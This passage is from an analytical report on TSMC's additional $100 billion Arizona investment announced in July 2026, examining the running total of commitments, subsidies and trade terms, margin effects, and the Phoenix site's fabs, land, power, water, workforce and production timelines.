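Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked Wei about two competitors, Samsung and Intel. Samsung could spend its large profits from memory chips on its foundry business, and Intel had the support of the US government. Several American companies were apparently talking to them. Wei replied, borrowing a line from a customer, that choosing a foundry is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven, where a shopper who dislikes one brand can try another shop. He estimated that changing foundries takes about five years.

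Sankar saw more of a threat, writing in the note LaPedus quotes that the new Arizona commitment could be a response to investment by Samsung and Terafab. Terafab is Elon Musk's planned chip factory complex in Texas, which has Intel as a technology partner. Wei did not give competing investment as a reason for the Arizona plan, but he told Hariharan that TSMC considers the competition every time it thinks about business.

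Sankar's explanation is plausible, partly because of the five-year delay that Wei described. The delay protects TSMC from losing customers quickly, but it also gives any customer who is short of chips a reason to start working with a second foundry immediately. By announcing more capacity years in advance, TSMC can give that customer a reason to wait. But TSMC would have wanted to announce early even if the shortage were its only concern, so the announcement does not show how worried it was about losing customers.

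In October, Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. The company was exploring a site in Texas and was open to working with Terafab, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). Wei was less concerned about rivals in packaging, because customers who find packaging capacity elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC.

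### Reactions from investors and Washington

Analysts mostly approved. Chan reported that William Li of Counterpoint Research called the larger investment plans essential to TSMC's long-term growth. Morningstar, the investment research company, thought TSMC's higher forecasts eased doubts about how long the AI boom would last, and attributed the larger capital budget to cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. Investors were less enthusiastic. *Chip giant TSMC to pour ‘largest’ $100B more into US* (Vartabedian, 2026) reported that TSMC's US-listed shares fell 3% that day and linked the fall to general unease about AI valuations. The Arizona plan may have had little to do with the fall, since TSMC also forecast a lower gross margin on the same call.

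Vartabedian reports that Wei called the investment "the largest foreign direct investment in US history", but those words are not in the transcript of the July call.

In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce attributed the investment to the trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan had announced in January. Under that deal, according to Chan, the United States cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods and Taiwan promised around $250 billion of new investment in American technology, including spending by TSMC. The department's release was online by 4:27 a.m. Washington time, less than two and a half hours after the earnings call began. Together with Trump's remark on 1 July, this timing suggests that officials knew of the plan well beforehand.

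The deal gave TSMC a reason to put new capacity in the United States, but it does not explain why the company was also building as fast as it could in Taiwan and Japan. Demand explains that better. Most likely, AI orders determined how much TSMC wanted to build, while politics and American customers influenced how much of it went to Arizona.

In his prepared statement, Wei thanked federal, state and city governments for their support. Later, comparing TSMC with Intel, he said, "We also got the government support, by the way, although we don't announce it," but did not say what the support was.

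The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the investment would create "tens of thousands of American jobs", Vartabedian reported. Wei did not say how many jobs it would create. TSMC's Arizona company had just over 3,000 employees in March 2025, so Lutnick was presumably including construction workers and suppliers. *TSMC Expands Arizona Investment by $100B as Earnings Soar*, an article in the Phoenix business magazine In Business, included Wei's statement and the company's results but no comment from state or city officials.

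### Taiwan's worry about its most advanced fabs

The American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, welcomed the plan. Its director, Raymond Greene, described the investment as a sign of confidence in US-Taiwan relations, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026).

Taiwan's government had to reassure its own public. On 17 July the Cabinet said that TSMC's most advanced technology would remain in Taiwan, Focus Taiwan reported. Many people in Taiwan see the chip industry as protection, because other countries have more reason to defend the island if they cannot replace its factories. That reason might weaken as TSMC becomes able to make more advanced chips in Arizona.

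In the same statement as the Arizona investment, Wei said that TSMC would keep investing in Taiwan and build 13 fabs there over the next several years, counting both leading-edge and packaging fabs. This doesn't show that TSMC had enlarged its plans for Taiwan, even though 13 is well above the "four or more" announced for Arizona. In 2025 the company had spoken of eleven wafer fabs in Taiwan, not counting packaging, and it may have finished some of those since.

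The evidence supports TSMC and the Cabinet on the newest technology. The company still starts production on its newest node in Taiwan and plans to keep about 90% of its research engineers outside Arizona. An overseas fab that receives each process some years later does not end Taiwan's lead.

On the July call, Wei did not update his estimate that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below would eventually be in Arizona. Under the same rough assumptions as before, that the fabs have equal capacity and eleven are in Taiwan, Arizona had four of the fifteen. Two more wafer fabs would raise its share to 35%, and four more would raise it to 42%. To keep Arizona at 30%, TSMC would need about 14 such fabs in Taiwan if it added two in Arizona, and about 19 if it added four.

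## How the new $100 billion adds to earlier commitments

TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona is a running total that the company reached in five steps between May 2020 and July 2026. Each figure after the first includes the one before it, so adding all five together gives $547 billion, about twice the actual plan.

| Announced | Added | Running total | Fabs added | Added per fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
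| May 2020 | $12 billion | $12 billion | 1 | $12 billion |
| December 2022 | $28 billion | $40 billion | 1 | $28 billion |
| April 2024 | $25 billion | $65 billion | 1 | $25 billion |
| March 2025 | $100 billion | $165 billion | 5 | $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $100 billion | $265 billion | 4 or more | $25 billion or less |

The fab counts include packaging fabs but not the research centre. The last two increases, made sixteen months apart, account for three-quarters of the money. The U.S. Department of Commerce starts its count at $65 billion, which it calls TSMC's original commitment, and adds two increases of $100 billion each.

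On 4 December 2026, Wei announced $100 billion at a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix, which seemed to be a sixth step. Trump said that this brought the total to $365 billion, and *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the money as an addition to the $265 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that it had not increased its investment and that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July, according to *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (凤凰网, 2026). A White House official nevertheless repeated the $365 billion figure.

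The total is still $265 billion, because TSMC is the better authority on its own plans and the number of facilities supports its version. In December the Arizona plan still consisted of 12 chip and packaging fabs and a research centre, the same as in July, and another $100 billion would presumably have paid for more.

### How large the sums are for TSMC

TSMC's capital budget covers buildings and machines at all its sites worldwide. In July the company raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. At the midpoint of the new range, $100 billion is about 1.6 years of capital spending and $265 billion is about 4.3 years.

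The Arizona plan will take much longer than that, because the same budget has to pay for fabs in Taiwan, Japan and Germany. But the budget is growing. Wei told analysts in July, "you bet that will continue to increase". Huang would not give a figure for the next three years. For 2027, 张 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. If Arizona received a third of a $75 billion annual budget, the new $100 billion would take four years to spend.

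TSMC could probably afford the Arizona plan without any help from the American government, as long as AI customers keep buying at about the present rate. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in NT$920 billion (about $29 billion), roughly twice what it spent on buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would bring in $100 billion in less than a year. TSMC also held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

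### Why the average cost per fab misleads

The average cost per fab, shown in the last column of the table, rose from $20 billion in March 2025 to as much as $25 billion in July 2026. This may not mean that comparable fabs became more expensive, because the averages mix wafer fabs with packaging fabs, which cost much less, and TSMC has not said how many of the new fabs are of each kind.

The new $100 billion is compatible with either a fall in the cost of a wafer fab since March 2025 or a rise of 40%, depending on which kinds of fab it pays for. These estimates assume that a packaging fab costs a quarter as much as a wafer fab, and they leave out the research centre. On that basis, the three wafer fabs and two packaging fabs of March 2025 cost as much as three and a half wafer fabs, or $29 billion per wafer fab. If the July money pays for two of each kind, a wafer fab costs $40 billion, and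 if it pays for three wafer fabs and one packaging fab, a wafer fab costs $31 billion. The Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's development agency, lists ten fabs and two packaging facilities in all, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). That count would make all four new fabs wafer fabs, at $25 billion each, but it conflicts with what Wei said in July.

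The earlier averages are no more reliable, because part of the $28 billion that TSMC added in December 2022 presumably went to the first fab, which was getting a newer process. The $40 billion plan averages $20 billion a fab.

A given sum bought more factory capacity in 2020 than it does now, because machine prices have risen and newer nodes need more machines. TSMC has also changed the processes it plans for several of the buildings without changing the stated total, so the totals are better read as rounded estimates than as itemized costs.

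### What TSMC has put into Arizona

TSMC can take many years to spend the total it has committed. Before money reaches Arizona, TSMC's board has to approve a transfer of capital to TSMC Arizona, the subsidiary that owns the site. Taiwan's government also reviews large investments abroad. By late September 2026 the economics ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about a sixth of the $265 billion TSMC has announced.

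Nearly half of the $44 billion came in a single approval. On 12 May 2026, TSMC (2026) announced that its board had agreed to put up to $20 billion into the Arizona subsidiary. The ministry had approved the investment by 2 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). Before that, it had approved about $24 billion over more than five years. Han's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (2026) reports that the $20 billion is for a wafer fab and an advanced packaging plant. The board and the ministry both acted before Wei announced the extra $100 billion, so the transfer was probably meant for fabs that TSMC had already promised.

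The $44 billion is only a rough guide to spending in Arizona. TSMC may not yet have transferred all of it, since the board sets an upper limit and the subsidiary needs the cash in stages. The subsidiary can also spend money from other sources, such as loans, federal grants and its own sales. The figure does show how much of its own capital TSMC had permission to invest, and how quickly that amount was growing.

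The board's other spending decisions are larger but cover the whole company. In August, less than four weeks after Wei's announcement, TSMC (2026) reported that the board had approved $29.4 billion for new capacity, construction and factory systems. The August resolutions included no new transfer to Arizona. The board approved another $40.9 billion in November, bringing the year's total to about $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026).

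The amount the board approved is more than twice the 2026 capital budget because the board approves machines and buildings well before TSMC pays for them. TSMC spent $29.5 billion worldwide in the second and third quarters of 2026 combined. The money for a new Arizona fab can appear in an announcement, a board approval and a year's capital expenditure, so adding those figures would count the same fab three times.

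### Grants and the tax credit

In 2024, the CHIPS Act award gave TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for its first three Arizona fabs. The Commerce Department pays the grants as the project reaches agreed milestones. The grants were about 10% of the $65 billion plan they were meant to support, and are 2.5% of the present plan.

The investment tax credit is potentially worth far more. It lets a company subtract part of the cost of a chip factory, including the machines, from its federal tax bill. A company that owes too little tax can receive the money as a payment. Congress set the credit at 25% in the CHIPS Act and raised it to 35% in July 2025 for factories and equipment that enter service after 2025. At that rate, $20 billion of qualifying spending would earn a $7 billion credit, more than TSMC's entire CHIPS grant.

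A 35% credit could offset much of the extra cost of building in Phoenix. If construction costs are five times as high there as in Taiwan, the same fab might cost 1.4 to 1.8 times as much overall. The credit would reduce that to about 0.9 to 1.2 times. This estimate somewhat understates Arizona's relative cost because it assumes that all the spending qualifies and ignores Taiwan's own tax breaks. It also leaves out higher wages once the fab is running, which the credit doesn't offset.

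To qualify for the credit under the CHIPS Act, a company must begin construction by 31 December 2026, though the factory can open later. The 2025 law raised the rate but did not change the deadline. A company can meet the requirement by starting significant physical work or by incurring at least 5% of the cost, provided it then continues to make progress on the project. TSMC held its groundbreaking for the fifth phase of the Phoenix site 27 days before the deadline.

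The deadline gave TSMC a reason to start before the new year, but the company was already short of capacity and would have wanted to hurry anyway. The deadline matters more for later fabs. Any that TSMC has not begun by then, under either test, will get no credit unless Congress extends the deadline. Losing the 35% credit would add up to $35 billion to the net cost of a $100 billion investment. This is one reason the $265 billion figure, calculated before subtracting any public support, is a poor guide to what the plan will finally cost TSMC.

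### The trade agreement with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), Taiwanese chip and technology companies are to make at least $250 billion of "new, direct investments" in American production of semiconductors, energy and AI. Taiwan's government separately promised credit guarantees of at least $250 billion, which would protect lenders if borrowers failed to repay. The guarantees are not part of TSMC's investment.

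In return, the United States lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and offered special treatment for chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president impose tariffs on imports for national security reasons. According to Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese company building new chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of Section 232 duty during construction, and pays a reduced rate on anything above that quota. After construction, it may import up to 1.5 times its American capacity duty-free.

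The quota is designed so that local production replaces imports without reducing the total number of chips American customers can get duty-free. For example, while TSMC is building a fab designed for 30,000 wafers a month, it could import the chips from 75,000 wafers a month without paying the duty. Once the fab is complete, the allowance drops to 45,000 wafers a month, but the fab can make the other 30,000.

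Each fab under construction lets TSMC ship more chips from Taiwan, so the company starts to benefit years before the fab makes anything and has a reason to keep starting new ones. The quota depends on capacity under construction, so the July announcement would not by itself have brought TSMC any relief.

The value of the quotas depends on the tariffs they protect TSMC from. Focus Taiwan quotes Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, as saying that the final rates and quotas were still open before the two sides signed the full trade agreement. They reached that agreement in February. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirmed that Taiwan would receive preferential treatment on chips and chipmaking equipment.

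### Does the new $100 billion count towards the pledge?

The July money almost certainly counts toward the January deal. The Commerce Department described it as "a result of" that deal, and TSMC announced it afterward, so it fits even the strictest reading of "new" investment. The disagreement is about whether the $100 billion TSMC announced in March 2025, ten months before the deal, also counts.

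Lutnick said in January that the $250 billion included this earlier money and that more would come, according to Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware also wrote that the pledge largely reflected existing plans, with about $100 billion from TSMC and a projected $30 billion from its suppliers. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the word "new" in the official terms.

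How much Taiwanese companies still have to invest depends on what counts toward the pledge. If both of TSMC's $100 billion tranches and the suppliers' $30 billion count, the shortfall is $20 billion. If only investments announced after the deal count, and the July tranche is the only one so far, the shortfall is $150 billion. Lutnick's version is probably the one that matters in practice, because his department negotiated the pledge and has an interest in showing that Taiwan is fulfilling it.

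The Reuters article also adds $85 billion of unannounced investment to TSMC's existing $165 billion, for a total of $250 billion from TSMC alone. This seems to be a mistake, because the $250 billion pledge covers Taiwanese companies in general. It may also explain some of the confusion between TSMC's total and Taiwan's. Taiwan's $250 billion and TSMC's $265 billion overlap, so adding them would double-count some of the investment.

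Cheng said the memorandum set no deadline for the companies to invest the $250 billion. The deal therefore gives TSMC political credit for a large announcement and leaves it free to match its building to demand, as it wants to do.

### What Arizona costs TSMC's shareholders

In October 2026 Huang estimated that TSMC's overseas fabs, including those outside the United States, would lower its gross margin by close to two percentage points over the year. He expected the reduction to grow to three to four points over the next several years as more American fabs start up. TSMC's forecasts imply revenue of about $176 billion for 2026, so two points equal roughly $3.5 billion. At the same revenue, three to four points would equal $5 billion to $7 billion a year.

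TSMC has been able to absorb the cost so far. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, about nine points higher than a year earlier, even though Arizona was producing more. In the second half of the year, the start of 2nm production in Taiwan lowered the margin by three to four points, more than the overseas fabs did. That effect should fade as yields improve and output rises. Higher American wages and construction costs are likely to last longer.

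Huang made his long-term forecast of three to four points before the July announcement and did not raise it when the plan grew by 61%. Perhaps the newest fabs will open too late to affect the years he had in mind. TSMC may also expect its sales from Taiwan to grow fast enough to keep the overseas fabs' share of revenue from rising much further.

The Arizona subsidiary's results have been erratic. According to TSMC's financial statements, it lost NT$14.3 billion in 2024, when its first fab was just starting up. It made a profit of NT$496 million in the first quarter of 2025 and NT$4.2 billion in the second, but only NT$41 million (little more than $1 million) in the third.

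Swings like these are normal for a site with one working fab and several more on the way. The subsidiary has to hire and train people for the next fabs before they sell any wafers. When a fab opens, TSMC also starts deducting the cost of its machines from profits, spread over about five years. For a fab with $20 billion of machines, the deduction is $4 billion a year regardless of output, so the charge per wafer is twice as high at half capacity as at full capacity. The second fab, due to start volume production in 2027, could therefore lower the subsidiary's profits again even if the first continues to do well.

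TSMC's Arizona site can make a profit even if it costs more to run than the company's sites in Taiwan, but its chips could then lower the company's average margin.

TSMC argues that a larger Arizona site will lower its costs there. In October, Huang said the company would use its growing scale to do this and would work with customers and suppliers to manage the remaining costs. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Several fabs on one site can share maintenance teams, spare parts, training, and supplies of gas and chemicals. Suppliers are also more willing to open plants near a customer with six or more fabs than near a customer with one.

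The forecast of wider dilution and this argument can both be right. If growth in Arizona raised the overseas fabs' share of revenue from 10% to 25%, and economies of scale cut the gap between their margin and Taiwan's from 20 percentage points to 14, dilution would rise from 2 points to 3.5 even though each wafer cost less to make.

The low dilution so far also does not prove that costs in Arizona are falling. Huang has credited the lower estimates partly to the larger scale of the whole company, and fast growth in Taiwan reduces the overseas fabs' share of revenue without lowering costs in Phoenix. TSMC does not publish the margin gap, which would settle the question.

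TSMC could also recover the extra cost by charging more, and demand is strong enough to allow it. When JPMorgan's Hariharan raised the subject in July, Wei joked that he was jealous of the memory makers' 86% gross margin. But he ruled out sudden, steep price rises, saying he did not want to squeeze customers out of the market. If he keeps to that, TSMC will have to offset most of the extra cost through savings at the fabs.

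## The Phoenix site at the end of 2026

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona wafer fab on 4 December 2026, when only the first was making chips. TSMC's Arizona page lists six wafer fabs, two packaging fabs and a research centre as "current plans underway". The company describes the July additions separately, as fabs it intends to build.

### The facilities already planned

| Facility | Technology | State in December 2026 | Target for volume production |
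|---|---|---|---|
| First wafer fab | N4 | In volume production | Reached in the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second wafer fab | N3 | Building complete, tools moving in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third wafer fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction, tools due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth wafer fab | N2 and A16 | Site preparation under way by July | No firm date |
| Fifth wafer fab | More advanced than N2 and A16, probably A14 | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No firm date |
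| Sixth wafer fab | More advanced than N2 and A16 | Planned | No firm date |
| First packaging fab | Advanced packaging, methods not announced | Early construction work | No firm date |
| Second packaging fab | Advanced packaging, methods not announced | Planned | No firm date |
| Research centre | Improvements to the processes in the Arizona fabs | Planned | Not applicable |

The second fab is the next to open. TSMC finished its structure in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Tools began to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026, on the schedule Chen (2026) had reported in July in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. At least nine months passed between the finished structure and the first tools, presumably because builders still had to fit out the clean room and its pipework. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona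 Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 for the first 3nm output, as TSMC did in October. TSMC's project timeline gives only the second half of the year.

TSMC has a strong reason to keep to that date. Customers are already short of 3nm chips, so it would lose sales by opening any new 3nm fab late. TSMC has not usually expanded a node's capacity beyond the level it planned, but in April 2026 it said it was making an exception for 3nm because of demand for AI chips. A new 3nm fab in Tainan is due in the first half of 2027, the Arizona fab a few months later and one in Japan in 2028.

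The third fab will be the first in Arizona to make nanosheet transistors. TSMC promises volume production there only "by the end of the decade", but Chen's date of September 2027 for the first tools suggests that the building is well advanced. GeekRadar reports that AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors there on the 2nm process, though AMD has not said when. AMD already sells that generation, so if early Phoenix wafers have faults, engineers can largely rule out the design and look for the cause in the fab.

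Chen reported in July that TSMC had begun preparing the site for the fourth fab, which usually means clearing and levelling the ground and laying utility lines before the foundations go in. TSMC therefore seems to be working on the second, third, fourth and fifth fabs at once, each at a different stage. Staggering the work can keep the same crews busy, because the people who pour foundations can move to the next fab when the people who install pipes take over the last one. However, a shortage of workers in one trade can delay several buildings.

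In 2025 TSMC said only that the fifth and sixth fabs would use processes more advanced than N2 and A16. In December it added A14 to the technologies it plans for Phoenix, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). It did not say which fab would use A14, but the fifth is the obvious candidate because it is the first planned only for processes beyond N2 and A16. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said she expected AMD to be among the first to use A14 in Arizona. TSMC's 2028 date for A14 applies to the process generally, and the company has given no year for Arizona.

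It is still unclear how many wafer fabs will follow the sixth. EconoTimes put the planned number at "between six and more than 10", but six was the plan before July. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* gives a total of 12 facilities, the same as Wei's, but describes all four of the new ones as fabs for 2nm or more advanced chips, leaving out the packaging fabs he included.

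### Two parcels of land

The original plot covers about 1,100 acres (4.5 square kilometres) in the far north of Phoenix, beside State Route 303 and near Interstate 17. By October 2025 TSMC was close to securing more land nearby.

TSMC bought the second parcel early in 2026. It paid about $197.25 million for 902 acres, according to Value the Markets' *TSMC's Ambitious Expansion Plans in Arizona*. That is roughly $219,000 an acre, and less than 0.1% of the $265 billion plan. Land is such a small part of the cost of a fab that TSMC could sensibly buy it before deciding what to build. The company can put new fabs next to the old ones if demand holds, at the risk of owning an idle plot if it weakens.

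The two parcels total about 2,000 acres, the area TSMC gave in December for what it now calls its North and South Campuses, so the South Campus is almost certainly the 902-acre parcel. Cirrone (2026), in *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*, describes the South Campus as part of the fifth phase, TSMC's term for the stage of construction that includes the fifth fab. The fifth fab is therefore most likely on the new land, even though TSMC announced the fab in March 2025, before it bought the land.

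Neither TSMC nor the city has given a location for the July 2026 fabs. The South Campus is the natural place for most of them, but it will probably have to hold some of the earlier facilities too.

The site should have enough room for twelve fabs and the research centre. The nine facilities planned by March 2025 would have averaged 122 acres each on the original plot. At that density, the thirteen facilities need about 1,590 acres, which leaves some 400 acres of the present site free, enough for three more. If TSMC moved the fifth fab because the original plot was too tight, each facility needs more than 122 acres and there is less spare room. Spread evenly over the whole site, the thirteen facilities would have 154 acres each. Value the Markets reports that Wei expects the two parcels to be enough for about a decade of growth, until the mid-2030s.

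### Electricity

A leading-edge fab runs day and night, and its power demand hardly falls at weekends. A single extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine draws about a megawatt, and the fans, pumps and chillers that keep the clean room stable also use a lot of power. On its Arizona page, TSMC promises energy-efficient buildings but gives no figure for the site's power demand.

If each wafer fab draws 200 megawatts, a plausible load for a large modern one, the six planned before July would need about 1.2 gigawatts, and ten would need about 2 gigawatts. The Palo Verde nuclear plant west of Phoenix, one of the largest in the United States, produces about 4 gigawatts and supplies utilities in several states. Six fabs would thus use an amount equal to nearly a third of its output, and ten would use half. Packaging fabs would add to this, though probably much less per building.

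Arizona Public Service, the local electric utility, has to meet this load while also supplying a fast-growing city and its data centres. Its lines and substations must be in place before TSMC can run the tools in a new fab, so a late substation can delay a fab as much as a late lithography machine can. TSMC plans to open its fabs one at a time, which can ease the problem by letting the utility add capacity in steps.

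Arizona's power supply also has an advantage over Taiwan's. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from gas that arrives by ship. In April 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East, Huang reassured analysts that Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas "through at least May". Arizona has nuclear and solar power and receives its gas by pipeline, so a shipping crisis would not directly cut off power to the Phoenix fabs.

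### Water

Fabs use large amounts of ultrapure water to rinse wafers between production steps, and Phoenix is in a desert. TSMC's main solution is to reuse the water. In December 2022 it said it was planning an industrial water reclamation plant that would bring the site close to "zero liquid discharge", where almost no waste water leaves as liquid. TSMC now expects to complete the plant in 2028 and to recycle at least 90% of the water.

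If a site recycles a share *r* of the water it uses, it needs a fresh supply of

(1 − *r*) × total use.

With 90% of their water recycled, ten fabs would need as much fresh water as one fab that recycled nothing. At 80%, they would need twice as much.

A site with near-zero discharge still consumes water, because its cooling towers evaporate water that has to be replaced. If TSMC's 90% refers only to the water that reaches the treatment plant, and not to all the water the site uses, the saving will be smaller than the formula gives.

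The second fab is due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, but the reclamation plant will not be ready until 2028, so two fabs will run without it for at least several months. TSMC first planned the plant when it had announced only two fabs, so a site with twelve will need either a much larger plant or more than one.

Phoenix's leaders have responded to concerns about water by seeking more supply rather than limiting the fabs. According to Focal News' *Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego to Join Trump at TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026), the mayor planned to use the December ceremony to press for Arizona's share of the Colorado River. The river provides a large part of the city's water, and the states that depend on it have argued for years over how to divide the shortages. Farms use most of Arizona's water, so even a large group of fabs would not determine whether the state has enough.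 But a fab cannot suspend production in a dry year the way a farmer can leave land idle, so each new fab makes the city's demand less flexible.

### Workers and suppliers

TSMC's Arizona company had more than 3,500 employees in July 2026, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC expects the first three fabs to create 6,000 direct jobs, and in December it said the whole site would support more than 18,000 on-site employees. That is about five times the July workforce, which had grown by roughly 500 since March 2025, or about 30 people a month. To reach 18,000 by the middle of 2035, TSMC would need to add about 140 a month.

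The slow growth so far is less worrying than that comparison suggests, because no new fab opened in those sixteen months and companies hire in bursts before an opening. "On-site employees" may also include suppliers' staff. Even so, the figures imply that TSMC expects to need fewer people per building as the site grows. The first three fabs average 2,000 jobs each, but if 1,000 of the 18,000 people work in the research centre, the average across twelve fabs is about 1,400. Packaging fabs may need fewer people, and neighbouring fabs can share specialists.

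Figures for construction jobs vary even more, largely because they count different things.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | TSMC, December 2022 | People who had helped to build the site by then |
| More than 20,000 | US government, for the first three fabs | Jobs added up over the whole project |
| 12,000 to 15,000 | Cirrone, November 2026 | People at work on the site at the time |
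| 30,000 | Focal News, December 2026 | Everyone who had worked on the site so far |
| More than 40,000 | TSMC, December 2026 | Jobs over the full build-out |

NIST, the federal agency that houses the CHIPS Act programme, is the source of the 20,000 figure and describes it as "accumulated" construction jobs. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026) says 30,000 construction workers are "already involved", twice Cirrone's upper figure. Focal News' figure is compatible with Cirrone's if it includes people who have since left. Cirrone's range is the most useful for judging whether TSMC can find enough workers, because it is the only one that counts workers at a single moment.

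Labour shortages have already slowed work on the first and third fabs. TSMC reached an agreement with the building unions after they complained about cheaper foreign labour. That agreement is now harder to uphold because the company needs crews for several fabs at the same time.

The CHIPS Act programme provides $65 million to train permanent staff, or about $11,000 for each of the 6,000 jobs at the first three fabs. TSMC runs free training for technicians, who do not need a degree, and the city points to regional training schemes such as the Future48 Semiconductor Workforce Accelerator. The Greater Phoenix Economic Council, which promotes the region to business, counts more than 140,000 local jobs in occupations relevant to chipmaking. TSMC's 18,000 jobs would equal about 13% of that number. Filling them by hiring from other local employers would leave those employers short of workers, including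 Intel, which has large fabs in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler.

The site also needs suppliers close by, because some materials are awkward to transport or store. The gas company Linde supplies nitrogen, oxygen and argon, which a plant can separate from the air on site. Air Liquide supplies hydrogen, helium and carbon dioxide. Helium is harder to secure, since it comes mainly from natural gas fields in a few countries. In April, TSMC said the conflict in the Middle East was likely to raise the price of certain gases and chemicals. It also said it bought helium and hydrogen from several regions and kept safety stocks.

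The City of Phoenix says Arizona has attracted more than 70 semiconductor expansions since 2020, worth over $314 billion. If that sum includes TSMC's full $265 billion, TSMC accounts for about 84% of it. Many of the other investors presumably came to serve TSMC, so a decision in Taiwan to slow the Phoenix fabs would affect their plans too.

### Growth around the site

Some of the strain will fall on neighbouring cities. Kristianto (2026), in *TSMC expansion could bring more jobs, housing growth and challenges to Surprise*, reported that communities such as Surprise, west of Phoenix, were preparing for the opportunities and difficulties of the expansion. One difficulty is housing. If every additional TSMC employee needed a home, they would need more than 14,000, not counting homes for people in the 20,000 indirect jobs the company predicts. Many of these people already live in the region,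 so the real number should be much lower. Developers are planning Halo Vista, a district of homes, hotels and shops around the fabs.

City and state officials answer such concerns mainly by pointing to the economic benefits. Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego said that the July investment reflected the city's ability to support such projects, and Governor Katie Hobbs has stressed jobs that can support a family. In April 2024 the Greater Phoenix Economic Council estimated that the first three fabs would bring Arizona $1.4 billion in tax revenue over 13 years, about $108 million a year. The council exists to attract investment, so its estimate is likely to be generous. The estimate also doesn't subtract the public cost of roads, schools and water supply for a growing population.

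### Where Arizona's wafers become finished chips

TSMC had no working packaging fab in Arizona at the end of 2026. It began early construction on the first one that year, GeekRadar reports, but has not said which packaging methods the fab will use or when it will open. Until it opens, the dies for AI processors such as Nvidia's Blackwell have to go to TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan.

Flying wafers to Taiwan is a small problem. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, or about 1,500 of the largest AI dies, so freight adds little to the price of each processor. The journey adds days to a process that lasts months. Dependence on Taiwan is a larger problem, because if an earthquake or a blockade stopped the packaging plants there, Phoenix could still make AI dies but TSMC could not turn them into working processors. Even without a disruption, wafers from Phoenix compete with those from Taiwan for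 the same scarce packaging capacity.

The other part of the plan is Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for other companies. In October 2024 it agreed to work with TSMC on advanced packaging at a plant in Peoria, Arizona, next to Phoenix. When Amkor broke ground there in October 2025, it expected to begin production in early 2028. Accounts that describe Apple's Arizona chips as already passing through Peoria are therefore probably describing the plan rather than what happened in 2026.

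The Amkor plant could be especially useful for phone processors, which don't need CoWoS. It also gives TSMC a second source of packaging in Arizona.

AI processors packaged in Phoenix will still need foreign parts, because most high-bandwidth memory is made in Asia. The memory would have to be shipped across the Pacific to Phoenix, whereas the dies are now shipped from Phoenix to Asia. Local packaging would still help customers worried about Taiwan, because much of the memory comes from South Korea and final assembly would no longer depend on plants in Taiwan.

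## When the new fabs could start production

TSMC has not given a production date for any of the fabs it announced in July 2026. When Lin asked about timing on the call on the day of the announcement, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna later asked whether TSMC would spend the $100 billion over three years or five. According to TSMC's transcript, Wei replied that the company had a plan but no firm schedule, since progress depended mostly on the market and customers' demand, and that it was trying to speed the plan up "as fast as possible".

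Wei then used almost the same words about TSMC's new fabs in Taiwan and Japan, so his answer does not put Arizona ahead of those sites. TSMC gave a year for the first two Arizona fabs, "by the end of the decade" for the third, and no firm date for those it announced in 2025 and 2026. The progress of the first three is the best evidence of when the new ones might open.

### How long the first three fabs took

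| Wafer fab | Announced | First target | Later targets | Volume production | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | May 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 4.5 years |
| Second | December 2022 | 2026 | 2027 or 2028, then 2028, then the second half of 2027 | Due in the third quarter of 2027 | About 4.7 years |
| Third | April 2024 | By the end of the decade | None | Probably 2028 or 2029 | About 4 to 5.5 years |

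In July 2023, a shortage of skilled installers pushed the first fab's target for volume production from 2024 to 2025, but the fab still started in 2024.

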